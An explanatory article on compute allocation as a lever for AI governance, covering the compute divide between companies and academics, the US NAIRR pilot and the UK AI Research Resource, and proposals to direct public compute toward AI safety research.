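# Compute allocation and public compute as a way to govern AI

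## What compute allocation is and why governments can use it

Compute allocation means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by deciding who gets computing power, how much they get and what they may use it for. Computing power, or compute, comes mostly from specialised chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs). Developers need compute to train AI models and to run them each time someone uses them. Researchers also need it to experiment on models that other people have built. A government allocates compute when it pays for a university group's time on a supercomputer on condition that the group studies how AI systems fail, or when it blocks a shipment of chips.

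Compute is one of three technical inputs to AI, alongside data and algorithms. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, report that the compute used for notable AI systems rose by a factor of 350 million in thirteen years, doubling roughly every six months. Chip performance per dollar doubled only every two to two and a half years, so much of the rise came from developers buying more chips. They had good reason to buy more, since researchers have found "scaling laws", regularities by which a model's error on its training task falls smoothly as compute, data and model size increase.

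Several of the paper's nineteen authors worked at OpenAI, which has an obvious stake in how governments treat chips. In their summary of the paper, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, Heim, Anderljung and two of their co-authors raise this point and call suspicion on these grounds healthy.

### Why compute, and not data or algorithms

It is hard for a government to influence which AI research happens by controlling algorithms, because once someone publishes an algorithm, anyone can copy it almost for free and no authority can withdraw it. The US government tried to restrict access to the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s and failed. Published datasets spread in the same way, as do trained models once their files are online. Talent is also hard to control, because nobody has a good measure of it and civil liberties rightly limit how far a state can direct scientists.

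Sastry and colleagues call compute *excludable* because chips are physical objects, and whoever holds them can stop others from using them, for example by disconnecting them from the network. Even the largest users can be excluded. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use. They rent from cloud providers such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google.

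Compute is also *rivalrous*, meaning that while one person's job is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can use it. Garrido-Merchán (2026) uses the word "subtractable" for the same idea in *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence*. A government can give everyone the same dataset at once, but someone has to decide who gets each hour on a supercomputer.

Compute is quantifiable, unlike good ideas, so it can be allocated in precise amounts. Anyone can count chips, and each chip has a known speed in FLOP (arithmetic operations) per second. Cloud companies often bill by the chip-hour. A funder can therefore award a fixed number of GPU-hours (one hour's use of one chip) and see afterwards how many the recipient used.

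Large amounts of compute are also *detectable*. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing fleet drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. Facilities on that scale are hard to hide, although Sastry and colleagues note that an operator could put a data centre underground, and that satellite photographs don't show what the chips inside are doing. Detectability matters a great deal to a regulator watching other people's machines, but much less to a funder handing out time on its own.

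Sastry and colleagues add the concentration of the supply chain to these properties. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, the *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and Nvidia accounts for over 60% of the world's AI compute. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. A few governments can therefore influence the whole flow of advanced chips.

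Compute allocation gives governments much more influence over research that needs thousands of chips than over research that needs ten. Better algorithms keep lowering the compute that a given capability requires, and some powerful systems never needed much. Heim and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes at a superhuman level and took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of what GPT-4 took.

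### What allocation is for

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute gives governments three capacities. *Visibility* is the ability to see who is developing and using advanced AI, for example by requiring cloud providers to report very large training runs. *Enforcement* is the ability to respond when somebody breaks the rules, for example by cutting off a developer's access to chips. *Allocation* is the ability to steer AI development by changing how AI capabilities are spread among people and projects. They describe four uses for allocation.

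A government can allocate compute to favour beneficial AI. Markets tend to undersupply public goods, so a state might give extra compute to projects in public health, climate, agriculture or education, or to technologies that reduce risk (an approach called differential technological development).

Compute allocation can also redistribute access. Within a country, this means moving compute towards universities, startups and community projects. Between countries, it might mean reserving some existing capacity, at a subsidised price, for developers in the Global South, since a handful of richer countries host the vast majority of the big cloud companies' AI data centres. Sastry and colleagues note that a cautious policymaker would rather send chips to states that can prevent their misuse, but those tend to be the richer states, so sending chips there deepens the inequality that the policy was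 meant to reduce.

A more drastic use of compute allocation is to change the overall pace of AI progress. Subsidies for chip factories have probably sped it up already. To slow it down, a government could cap the number of AI chips that manufacturers produce each year, or buy up chips and release them gradually from a "compute reserve". A cap would raise prices, which would most hurt people who already struggle to afford compute.

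The last use is a joint project, in which several countries pool money for a computing cluster that few of them could justify alone. People often call such a project a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory.

These uses include both withholding compute and providing it. The US government withheld compute in October 2022, when it prohibited sales to Chinese organisations of the chips most relevant to AI. Withholding requires legal power over other people's chips and a way to catch smugglers. A science ministry can provide compute without any new law on AI, because it needs only a budget and a way to pick recipients.

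A government that wants to steer how its support is used may prefer to give compute rather than money, because a GPU-hour can only be used for computation. Sastry and colleagues concede that many economists see good theoretical reasons to prefer cash to gifts in kind. The usual argument is that recipients know best what they lack, and a laboratory short of engineers gains little from more chips.

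Allocated compute can be used for any computation, though, and the paper itself calls allocation "a blunt tool for public policy" because it depends on knowing in advance which people and projects will do good and which will do harm. Real users do some of each. A cluster that can test whether a model deceives people can also train a more capable model, and the operator cannot easily tell which is happening. It can see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, but the instructions running on the chips are too low-level to easily show what the work is for. Closer monitoring threatens the privacy of everyone on the machine. Allocation therefore depends mostly on the judgement that a selection panel makes before the work begins. A panel that judges badly may deny compute to harmless work, or give it to projects that waste it or should not be sped up.

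### The compute divide

The case for providing compute starts with how unevenly it is distributed now. In *The De-democratization of AI*, Ahmed and Wahed (2020) studied 171,394 papers from 57 computer science conferences and called the gap between large firms and non-elite universities the "compute divide". The term now usually refers to the wider gap separating AI companies from academics and nonprofits.

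Universities used to build most of the machine learning models that used the most compute for their time, but companies now do. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) took 650 notable models and examined the quarter that used the most compute for their time. Academic laboratories made about 65% of these in the early 2010s and about 10% in the early 2020s. By 2022, teams made up only of company researchers made around 81%. The newest count, from Stanford HAI, lists 95 notable models for 2025, of which companies made 87 (91.6%), universities made one, and collaborations and other bodies made the rest. That count covers all notable models, not just those that used the most compute, so the two series can't be joined into a single trend, but both strongly suggest that universities are giving up building large models.

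Estimates of who uses the chips show a similar pattern. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, converting each type of chip into the equivalent number of Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre GPU.

| Who | Compute in use |
|---|---|
| OpenAI, December 2025 | about 1,743,000 H100-equivalents |
| Google DeepMind, December 2025 | about 1,583,000 H100-equivalents |
| Anthropic, December 2025 | about 1,190,000 H100-equivalents |
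| Typical academic AI researcher, 2024 survey | about 4 GPUs at a time |

The last row comes from a survey cited in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research* (Allen and Taufer, 2026). In the same survey, 85% of academic respondents had no budget for cloud computing. Published work is consistent with this. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers on foundation models (large models that serve many purposes) used a median of four GPUs, though only about one in six papers gave a number. The table exaggerates the contrast because it compares whole companies with single researchers, and around half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to serving its users. The company estimates are also rough, with a plausible range for Google DeepMind of 1 million to 2.5 million. Any reasonable correction would still leave a very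 large gap between the companies and academic researchers.

Money explains much of the gap, but perhaps not all of it. Besiroglu and colleagues add that large clusters need dedicated engineers, whom university departments rarely employ, and that the leading industrial laboratories often belong to cloud companies or partner with them. They also suggest that academics have more varied interests and that many of their questions don't need much compute, which would make part of the gap a matter of choice.

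Researchers at CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, have argued that compute is a weaker policy tool than policymakers hope. They concluded that talent was probably the bigger constraint for most people in the field, based partly on a survey of more than 400 AI researchers that *Resource Democratization*, by Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues, also reports. They also thought that growth in the compute needs of the largest models was slowing. That second judgement has not held up well. According to Stanford HAI, world AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, and the training compute of notable models has kept rising.

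The point about talent is stronger, because compute is no use to a group that cannot run a cluster. More compute also does not guarantee influential work, as the title of *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (2026), a study of papers about language processing, states. Hao and colleagues did find that papers backed by more computing power tended to collect more citations, but well-equipped institutions have other advantages, such as reputation, that could produce the same pattern.

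A survey of what constrains researchers may also miss those who gave up on large experiments years ago, because they will not name compute as the obstacle to their current, smaller projects. Besiroglu and colleagues have evidence of such a shift. Across the 25 largest subfields of machine learning, a 10% rise in compute-related words in paper abstracts was associated with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers from purely academic teams. Many academics turned instead to studying models that companies had trained and released. This is sensible for researchers with four GPUs, but it lets companies decide which models outsiders can examine. In 2025, developers released 80 of the 95 notable models without their training code.

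So a lack of compute probably doesn't hold back the typical AI researcher, but it is clearly a barrier for the smaller number who want to train large models or study their inner workings independently. Extra compute could most directly help these researchers.

### Public compute

Governments have responded by funding programmes that give particular groups access to compute. Davies and Vipra (2025) call this "public compute" in *Computing Commons*, a study for the Ada Lovelace Institute in London. Their definition is deliberately loose. "Public" refers to the source of the money, so a programme can qualify even if its machines are not publicly owned or its results are not open to all.

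Governments can allocate compute in three main ways. They can pay for new machines built for AI, such as Dawn in Cambridge and Isambard-AI in Bristol, the first two supercomputers of the UK's AI Research Resource (AIRR), funded by a £250 million investment, according to *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026). They can give researchers credits or vouchers to spend with commercial cloud companies, as India does. Or they can share out time on existing general science supercomputers, such as those of the US Department of Energy. Programmes can combine these approaches.

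Each option has a weakness. Vouchers are the quickest to set up because cloud companies already have the machines and staff, but the money goes to the firms whose dominance helped prompt the policy. Epoch AI estimates that five of them (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. New public machines reduce dependence on these firms, but the government still has to buy the chips from someone and commit to hardware that ages fast. General-purpose supercomputers serve many sciences at once, and Davies and Vipra warn that their funding can be spread too thinly. They can still support serious AI work. ProtT5-XXL, the largest self-supervised model (one that learns from raw data without human labels) that Besiroglu and colleagues could credit to an academically led team, used supercomputers at the Department of Energy's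 Oak Ridge laboratory. However, ProtT5-XXL took less than 1% of the compute of the largest industry model.

Public money does not automatically reach the people with the least compute. Allen and Taufer report that between 2014 and 2023, researchers at R1 universities, the most research-intensive class in the United States, accounted for about 71% of the users of the country's shared academic computing resources and roughly three-quarters of the computing time.

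## How the US and UK programmes hand out compute

The United States and the United Kingdom both give researchers computing time but leave them to cover their other costs. The US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) matches researchers with machines that other bodies already run and with capacity that companies donate, as it has no supercomputers of its own. The UK government bought the machines in its AI Research Resource (AIRR), so officials can allocate the time themselves.

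### NAIRR

In January 2023 a task force that Congress had set up to plan NAIRR proposed spending $2.6 billion on it over six years, to narrow the compute divide. The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of American academic science, launched a much smaller two-year pilot in January 2024, and researchers still apply to it nearly three years later. The pilot relies on 14 other federal agencies and 28 private partners for computing time, datasets, models and expertise, according to NSF's *Foundations for Operating the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource* (2025).

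Researchers and educators at American universities, nonprofits and public agencies can apply. The NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* also admit startups and small businesses, provided they hold federal grants. For the first call, in 2024, the NAIRR Pilot asked for a description of no more than three pages and a CV for the team leader. The three pages had to cover:

- the scientific goal, with a timetable and a plan for publishing the results
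- an estimate of the compute and storage needed, in GPU-hours or a similar unit, with data to support it
- how much help the team would need from the staff who run the machine
- the team's experience, including the systems it had recently used and at what scale

Staff from several of the participating computing sites reviewed the requests, so applicants had to leave out anything proprietary. The reviewers considered how well a project fitted the theme of the call (safe and trustworthy AI in the first one), whether the team was ready to start, whether the method was feasible and whether the work needed a large machine. Requests that arrive by the 15th of a month typically get a decision by the end of the next month, so applicants wait between about six and eleven weeks, which is quick for a public research grant.

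The organisers then match each project to a machine. Applicants in the first call named a preferred machine and a fallback, and the pilot later added a "Choose for me" option. The pilot sets no upper limit on requests. If a good project needs more time than its chosen machine has free, the organisers try to move it to one with room. Moving a project can be awkward because the machines differ so much. Two of the six computing resources in the original pilot, Neocortex and the AI Testbed at Argonne National Laboratory, used experimental AI chips instead of GPUs. A team that has written its software for Nvidia GPUs may have to rework it. Each provider also has its own eligibility rules and privacy protections, and some federal sites restrict access by citizenship.

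The NAIRR pilot posts the name of each successful project's leader and a summary of the project online, and it requires results to be "open and publishable". A team that expects to produce commercial intellectual property must make its own arrangements with a computing centre. According to Columbia University's *National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot*, projects now have twelve months to finish, up from six, and teams submit two short progress updates and a three-page final report.

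NAIRR does not pay salaries and expects applicants to already have research funding. This favours established groups, so the programme will struggle to reduce the dominance of the most research-intensive universities in shared academic computing.

Donors can also influence which research gets done. In 2025 Microsoft offered up to $3.5 million in cloud credits, through a NAIRR track called Deep Partnerships, to teams working on drug discovery, new materials or chip design (AIM-AHEAD, *NAIRR Pilot Deep Partnerships Now Accepting Project Submissions*). These are reasonable topics, but they don't include testing the products of companies like Microsoft.

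### How much compute the pilot had

CSET estimated the combined speed of the pilot's original machines, as of April 2024, at 3.77 exaFLOP per second (3.77 × 10¹⁸ operations each second), equivalent to roughly 5,000 H100 chips. About 87.5% of this came from the Summit supercomputer at Oak Ridge, which was due to be retired that October. The other machines together were equivalent to only about 600 H100s. CSET did not count resources that partners added later, so the estimate is a poor guide to the pilot's size today.

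Even the figure of 5,000 chips overstated what NAIRR projects could use, because they shared most of the machines with other sciences. CSET therefore also estimated the total computation that the pilot had allocated to AI projects, at about 3.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. One team using all of it perfectly could have trained a model like GPT-3.5 once, but not GPT-4. The organisers instead split it among many projects.

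### NAIRR's present state

According to Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, the pilot had connected about 900 research teams and educators in all 50 states to AI resources after two and a half years, up from just over 400 after eighteen months.

In September 2026 NSF awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to set up a permanent office for the programme, the NAIRR Operations Center, with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. The new center will run a single national web portal, train and support users, coordinate the organisations that supply machines, and gradually take over the pilot's functions. Users will have a forum with an elected chair and board.

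The award gives the center about $7 million a year to make existing resources easier to use, but it will not add any compute for researchers. NSF's call for proposals doesn't allow the money to be spent on buying or operating research hardware, apart from minor supporting equipment, and the center can't run competitions to select and fund new machines. NSF and its partners will still have to find those resources elsewhere. NSF will review the center's performance after 24 months and may renew the award for another five years if money is available.

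No law establishes NAIRR. The CREATE AI Act would do so, making the programme harder for a future administration to drop. The science committee of the House of Representatives approved one version in September 2024 (Axios, 2024), but it did not become law. Members introduced the current version, H.R. 2385, in March 2025, and the committee approved it 29–0 in June 2026, after adding a requirement that NAIRR's resources work with one another. The committee's page for the bill, *H.R. 2385, CREATE AI Act* (2026), lists no later step.

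A unanimous vote suggests that hardly anyone objects to NAIRR itself, but the CREATE AI Act may still be drawn into a harder argument over whether to override state AI laws. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) describes a separate bipartisan draft, led by Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, that would put NAIRR into law as part of a package that also overrides many of those laws. Even if Congress passes the CREATE AI Act, it will still have to approve the funding separately.

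### AIRR

The British government announced £300 million for AIRR's first phase at its AI Safety Summit in November 2023, triple what it had promised that spring, according to *£300 million to launch first phase of new AI Research Resource* from UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the national research funder. Salmon later put the figure for the first two machines at £250 million. In August 2024 a newly elected Labour government withdrew £500 million that its predecessor had promised for expansion. Five months later it pledged to expand AIRR twentyfold by 2030, and its *UK Compute Roadmap* (2025) committed over £1 billion to the plan.

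Construction of the first machines continued through these reversals. A minister's answer to Parliament, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes them at three dates. In July 2024 Isambard-AI, in Bristol, was still under construction, and a few early users had access to about 400 chips of the Dawn machine in Cambridge. By July 2025, when AIRR formally launched, Isambard-AI had 5,448 Nvidia chips and Dawn had 1,024 Intel chips. Both were unchanged in April 2026. In October 2026, about fifteen months after the formal launch, UKRI replaced Dawn with Zenith, a new Cambridge machine built with AMD and Dell. That interval gives some idea of how often a government that owns its machines may have to replace them.

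The roadmap's target is to expand AIRR from 21 to 420 "AI exaFLOPS". These figures aren't comparable with NAIRR's 3.77 exaFLOPS, and they exaggerate AIRR's relative size, because they count low-precision arithmetic, which AI chips do several times faster than the 16-bit arithmetic that CSET counted. Measured in chips, Isambard-AI is about the size of the whole original NAIRR pilot. A twentyfold expansion would give AIRR the equivalent of roughly 109,000 Isambard-AI chips, or about 6% of the compute that Epoch AI estimates OpenAI was using at the end of 2025.

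Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Apply via time awarded by UKRI* compares the three routes by which researchers and firms can apply for compute time. The last column of this table converts each award into the number of chips it would keep running continuously.

| Route | Who can apply | GPU-hours | Time limit | Chips in constant use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Researchers in universities, companies and other UK organisations | Up to 10,000 | 3 months | Up to about 5 |
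| Rapid Access | UK micro, small and medium-sized organisations | Up to 20,000 | 3 months | Up to about 9 |
| AI Open Access | UK researchers and AI developers whose work fits the government's AI-for-science priorities | 50,000 to 1,400,000 | 6 or 12 months | About 6 to 320 |

A Gateway award thus provides about as many chips as the typical academic in Allen and Taufer's survey already had, though Isambard-AI's chips are probably faster. It suits a team that wants to test its software before asking for more compute.

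Gateway applications are simple. Under the rules in UKRI's *Isambard-AI and Zenith AIRR supercomputers*, a single member of staff gives each one a light review, asking whether the project uses AI in a new way, what it will produce and how it supports government priorities. Staff sort the applications into three tiers and award time every two weeks. If there isn't enough time for everyone in the top tier, they draw lots, giving priority to people who have never used AIRR. Any time left goes to the middle tier, where they may also draw lots. Successful applicants should get access about a month after applying, and anyone who misses out has to apply again.

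Applicants for the largest awards, made through UKRI's *AIRR compute opportunity*, must each review up to five other proposals, and UKRI automatically rejects anyone who doesn't deliver the reviews on time. It assigns them proposals from a different pool so that they can't improve their own ranking by marking down competitors. Reviewers consider the project's ambition, its fit with the priority areas, how the team will handle ethical issues, and whether the team has used GPUs before and needs more. Staff then sort the proposals into tiers and draw lots as in the Gateway route, and officials from UKRI and the science ministry make the final decision.

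This arrangement saves UKRI from having to recruit hundreds of outside experts, and the lottery is an honest way to choose between proposals that reviewers can't reliably rank. Requiring previous GPU experience reduces the risk of giving a million GPU-hours to a team that can't use them, but it also makes it harder for newcomers to get a large award. In an earlier route for mid-sized awards, UKRI let teams without a track record apply, but limited the risk by treating their first month as a trial and holding back most of their computing time until they had shown that their software worked at scale.

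### Companies and the AI Security Institute

The rules on commercial use have changed substantially since the government first funded Isambard-AI. The original grant conditions, which the university's computing centre publishes as *Schedule 1*, ruled out commercial use and required users to share their useful results with the public. The Rapid Access route is now meant to help small firms develop AI products before they reach the market, according to the UK government's *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*.

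UK subsidy law limits how much help these firms can get. In a Gateway project, for example, donated compute can cover at most 70% of the cost of a small firm's industrial research, or 25% of the cost of a large firm's product development. The firm pays the rest.

Start-ups that the UK government invests in have a separate route to compute. The government's £500 million Sovereign AI fund can give each of them up to 1 million GPU-hours, according to the University of Bristol's *Isambard-AI supercomputer powers £500m UK Sovereign AI fund*.

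The AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, also gets its own share. The original grant conditions named its predecessor, the Frontier Model Taskforce, as a user, and the 2025 roadmap guarantees AISI "dedicated" access. AISI decides how to use this time, so its researchers don't have to compete in UKRI's calls or wait for a deadline when a new model appears. This is the most direct way either country reserves public compute for safety work.

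The roadmap doesn't give the size of AISI's share, in GPU-hours or as a percentage, so nobody outside government can tell whether safety testing gets a large part of the machine or a very small one. When the roadmap appeared, techUK, a trade body for technology companies, said the new allocation model, including AISI's part in it, needed more detail.

The larger the share of Isambard-AI reserved for AISI or start-ups, the less time other applicants get, because the machine has no spare capacity. Simon McIntosh-Smith, who directs the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing, said in a mid-2026 episode of the centre's *Node to Node* that Isambard-AI is "full all the time" and that every call attracts requests for far more time than it can offer. The machine reached about 4,000 users in its first year. UKRI and the ministry can also pause anyone's access for urgent national needs, although they promise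 to give as much notice as possible and to help reschedule the work.

The government plans to add rented cloud capacity and another large supercomputer. Until these are available, officials can give one group faster access to compute only by making another group wait.

### What the largest award can do

The biggest award in either programme's published rules is AIRR's 1.4 million GPU-hours. To convert it into computation, assume that each chip can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second at 16-bit precision, and that the software achieves 40% of that speed, since chips spend much of their time waiting for data and for one another:

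1,400,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.4 ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP

Isambard-AI's 5,448 chips supply about 47.7 million GPU-hours a year, so the award takes up about 3% of the machine's annual time. Thirty-four such awards would leave nothing for AISI, the start-ups or the small trial projects.

This is a lot of compute by academic standards. CSET's figures imply that Meta's Llama 2-70B, a widely used open model from 2023, took less than 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a team could train a model of that size from scratch using less than half of its award. The award is also at least comparable to the total compute that the original NAIRR pilot had allocated, according to CSET, assuming the same utilisation for both.

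AIRR's largest award, 1.4 million GPU-hours, is far too small to train a frontier model. By CSET's figures, GPT-4, released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times as much as the award provides. Developers rarely disclose how much compute their newest models took, but the size of their fleets gives an idea. If an H100 counts as equal to one of Isambard-AI's chips, Anthropic's fleet at the end of 2025, as estimated by Epoch AI, could deliver the whole award in about 70 minutes. A single training run using a tenth of that fleet for 90 days would use over 180 times as much compute as the award.

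## Proposals to direct compute toward safety

Most proposals to steer compute toward safety are based on differential technological development, the principle of speeding up technologies that reduce risk relative to those that increase it. A funder following this principle tries to change the order in which technologies arrive, which doesn't require stopping AI progress. For example, the funder might want defences against AI-assisted cyberattacks to be ready before the attacks become common.

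Sastry and colleagues explain why compute suits this purpose. If better algorithms and hardware halved the number of chips required every year, a task that needs 1,000 chips today would need about one in ten years, too few for any government to track. But because a dangerous capability would need many chips at first, the owners of large clusters will usually reach it well before everyone else. A government that can influence those owners can use the years in between to build defences, for instance in cybersecurity and biosecurity.

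Cost is another reason to subsidise safety. Some researchers expect a "safety tax": a safe AI system will cost much more to build than one prone to accidents. Companies racing against each other may be unwilling to pay it, and free compute could cover part of the extra cost.

The proposals range from adding a theme to a call for applications to buying up most of the world's advanced chips.

### Naming safety as a priority

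The cheapest method is to tell reviewers to favour safety projects. It needs no new money or institution. The NAIRR Pilot tried it in its first call, in 2024, which put "Safe, Secure and Trustworthy AI" ahead of all other subjects and listed five research aims:

- testing, evaluating, verifying and validating AI systems
- making models more accurate, valid and reliable while controlling bias
- making trained models easier to interpret and better at protecting privacy
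- making models less vulnerable to adversarial attacks (inputs designed to make them fail)
- finding better ways to assure that models follow societal values and safety guarantees

Some of these aims are very broad. Almost everyone in machine learning wants more accurate models, so a team could fit the theme without changing its plans. Reviewers could also consider other subjects, such as healthcare, as a second preference. The first 35 awards included work on the safety and security of language models, but also on mapping permafrost damage and identifying farm pests, according to the US Department of Energy's *National AI Research Resource Pilot Awards First Round Access to 35 Projects* (2024).

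Safety came first in only one call. On 6 May 2024, the day the awards came out, the pilot opened a new call. ALCF's *NAIRR Program*, a page from Argonne's computing facility, lists the new call's thirteen focus areas, one of which combined AI safety, reliability, security and privacy. The change of government in 2025 can't explain this demotion, because the Biden administration, which had launched the pilot, was still in office.

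The pilot later cut the list to six areas, none of which contains the word "safety". *Requesting Resources via the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) Pilot* (Michael and Middelkoop, 2025) marked the six as updated in September 2025, and *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) presented the same six in January 2026.

Safety is an even smaller part of AIRR's calls. The table includes the UK government's *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity* (2025), UKRI's 2026 call for the largest awards, and the start-up route in Sovereign AI's *Offer Beyond Investment*.

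| Call | Listed themes | Where safety appears |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR, first call, 2024 | Safe, secure and trustworthy AI, with other subjects second | The main theme |
| NAIRR, from May 2024 | 13 areas, from AI methods for science to farming and manufacturing | One area |
| NAIRR, September 2025 and January 2026 | 6 areas, including automation, simulation, open-source tools and training | Interpretability, security and trust share an area with scientific discovery |
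| AIRR, June 2025 | Fundamental AI, biosciences, materials, defence and national security | Not listed |
| AIRR AI Open Access, 2026 | Scientific discovery, engineering biology, fusion, materials, medicine, quantum technology | Not listed |
| AIRR for start-ups | Compute efficiency, new models, health, scientific discovery, trust and assurance, dual-use systems | "Trust & assurance" |

A safety researcher could probably have applied to the 2025 AIRR call under "fundamental AI research". But reviewers had no instruction to prefer a safety project to one on robots, a topic the call did single out. Safety work on Britain's AIRR computers therefore depends heavily on the AI Security Institute's own share of computing time.

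A theme can also fail because it only helps reviewers choose among the applications they receive. If few safety researchers apply, or few of those who do are ready to use a large machine, most of the computing time will go to other work.

### How much of the compute goes to safety

No one appears to have published the share of NAIRR's awards or computing time that goes to safety research. An outsider could estimate it from the project summaries and awards that the pilot posts online.

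*Trust Issues*, by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, examines grants from the NSF directorate that funds most of the agency's AI research. For each fiscal year from 2018 to 2022, FAS drew 100 abstracts at random from a broad search, removed those that weren't about AI and sorted the rest by hand. It estimated that about 10–15% of the directorate's AI funding each year went mainly to trustworthy AI, with no clear trend. Research on robustness and safety received about 6%, while interpretability and fairness received about 2% each. Privacy research grew from under 1% to roughly 5 or 6%. Including projects with trustworthiness as only a secondary aim raised the total to about 18%.

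These figures are rough because each year's estimate rests on fewer than 100 grants and, as FAS warns, the sorting relied heavily on individual judgement. For example, a project's method might make a model both easier to interpret and better at its task, and whoever sorts the project has to decide which aim is the main one. The figures also measure money rather than compute, and some safety research, such as mathematical work on robustness, needs very little compute. NAIRR's safety share could easily be well above or below 15%.

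FAS counted spending on university computing clusters as "capabilities" research because clusters are useful for AI work in general. By that rule, most NAIRR spending would count as capabilities research too, unless someone checked what each team did with its computing time.

### A fund for safety alone

A funder can keep safety research from having to compete with research on fusion or farm pests by setting up a separate fund. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project supports only research on AI alignment, which aims to make AI systems safe and controllable. The UK government launched it with cash and up to £5 million in cloud credits from Amazon Web Services. In 2025 the institute awarded grants of between £50,000 and £1 million through the project. Recipients can therefore hire people as well as run experiments, whereas a NAIRR or AIRR award doesn't allow hiring.

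The fund has since grown to over £27 million. The UK AI Security Institute names OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services among the fund's backers. Companies that sell AI are helping to pay for research into its faults, which gives them at least an opportunity to influence which topics are studied.

### Access to models as well as chips

Researchers can often study how a large model fails without training one. *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* (Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane, 2022) therefore argued that NAIRR, then still being planned, should offer structured access as well as a compute fund. A compute fund gives researchers compute or credits instead of cash, while structured access lets them use large models through a controlled interface without receiving a copy.

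Their main example is a paper that found anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. They estimated that the researchers had sent fewer than 10,000 prompts, with about 20 tokens (words or parts of words) in each prompt and each reply. OpenAI charged $0.06 per 1,000 tokens:

10,000 × (20 + 20) × $0.06 ÷ 1,000 = $24

Anderljung and colleagues put the cost of a study at under $100, allowing a generous margin. Training GPT-3 had cost an estimated $4.6 million, enough to pay for 46,000 such studies.

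The saving is real, but a bias study is especially cheap because it needs only the model's replies. Researchers who want to trace what happens inside a model need more compute and much deeper access. The proposal already included a request for an interface that would support this interpretability research and let researchers fine-tune models (train them further on new data). It also included an argument that outsiders could analyse a model's inner workings remotely without obtaining its weights, the numbers that define it.

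NAIRR would host some models and let researchers use their compute budgets on models hosted elsewhere. Its staff would monitor use for signs of abuse, and researchers would have to apply separately for the models that are easiest to misuse.

The main difficulty is persuading companies to take part. Anderljung and colleagues suggested paying them, protecting their intellectual property with strong security, and pointing out that the public trusts safety claims more when outsiders have checked them. They also suggested starting with academics' models, since academics share more readily. These measures would not require companies to open the models that most need outside study.

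NAIRR has adopted part of the idea. Dahan and colleagues list Anthropic and OpenAI among the companies whose model services researchers can request. Michael and Middelkoop give applicants a sample request for about $16,000 worth of OpenAI tokens over a year and no chips. But the companies run these services, so they decide how closely researchers can examine the models.

Researchers who win access to a model aren't always allowed to use it. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined the public terms of ten academic access programmes, including NAIRR and six run by AI companies. Nine stated who could apply, but six didn't state how long access would last and seven reported no measure of use or results. Eight or nine, depending on the coding pass, didn't clearly establish that an award winner could begin the intended work without further action by their university.

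Lavinda calls this gap between receiving an award and being allowed to use it the "authorization gap", and she experienced it herself. A company had awarded her a workspace with 25 seats, but her university required a review of even free AI tools. She requested a review and received an automated ticket, but had no substantive reply eighteen days later or by the time she published.

Evidence from one university is not enough to tell how common such delays are. The count of eight or nine is also weak evidence, because it includes unclear cases and the two AI-assisted coding passes agreed on only five of the ten programmes. Both passes recorded NAIRR's time limit as unstated, although the pilot's guidance gives twelve months. Still, the study suggests an easy improvement, which is for programmes to report how many awards lead to any research use and how long that takes. The delay could matter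 a lot for safety research, since a company may have replaced the model by the time a university approves the work.

### Closer review for larger awards

Themes and model access promote safety research, but a compute fund may also support projects that create risks. Heim and Anderljung (2022) proposed *tiered access* in *Future of Compute Review*, a submission to a British government review of the country's computing needs. Small requests would get a light check, while teams making larger requests would also have to show that they had looked for ways their model could cause harm and had planned how to prevent that harm.

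The argument is that models trained with more compute tend to perform better, and better models can do more good or harm. The size of a compute award is therefore a rough guide to how much good or harm the project could do, and the funder knows the size before the work starts.

AIRR and NAIRR both already vary their reviews, and NAIRR assigns reviewers according to a request's size and complexity. But reviews in both programmes mostly assess scientific merit and readiness. UKRI's criteria for its largest awards include ethics, but the same four criteria apply whether a team requests 50,000 GPU-hours or 1.4 million. Tiered access would add a safety review that gets stricter as the request grows.

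However, compute is an imperfect guide to danger. Heim and Anderljung's submission describes how scientists took an AI system built for drug discovery and had it search for the most toxic molecules instead of the least toxic. It proposed several new molecules that it predicted would be deadlier than known chemical weapons. A specialised model like this would probably fall into a low tier. So would a project that fine-tunes a powerful existing model, because someone else has already done the compute-intensive training.

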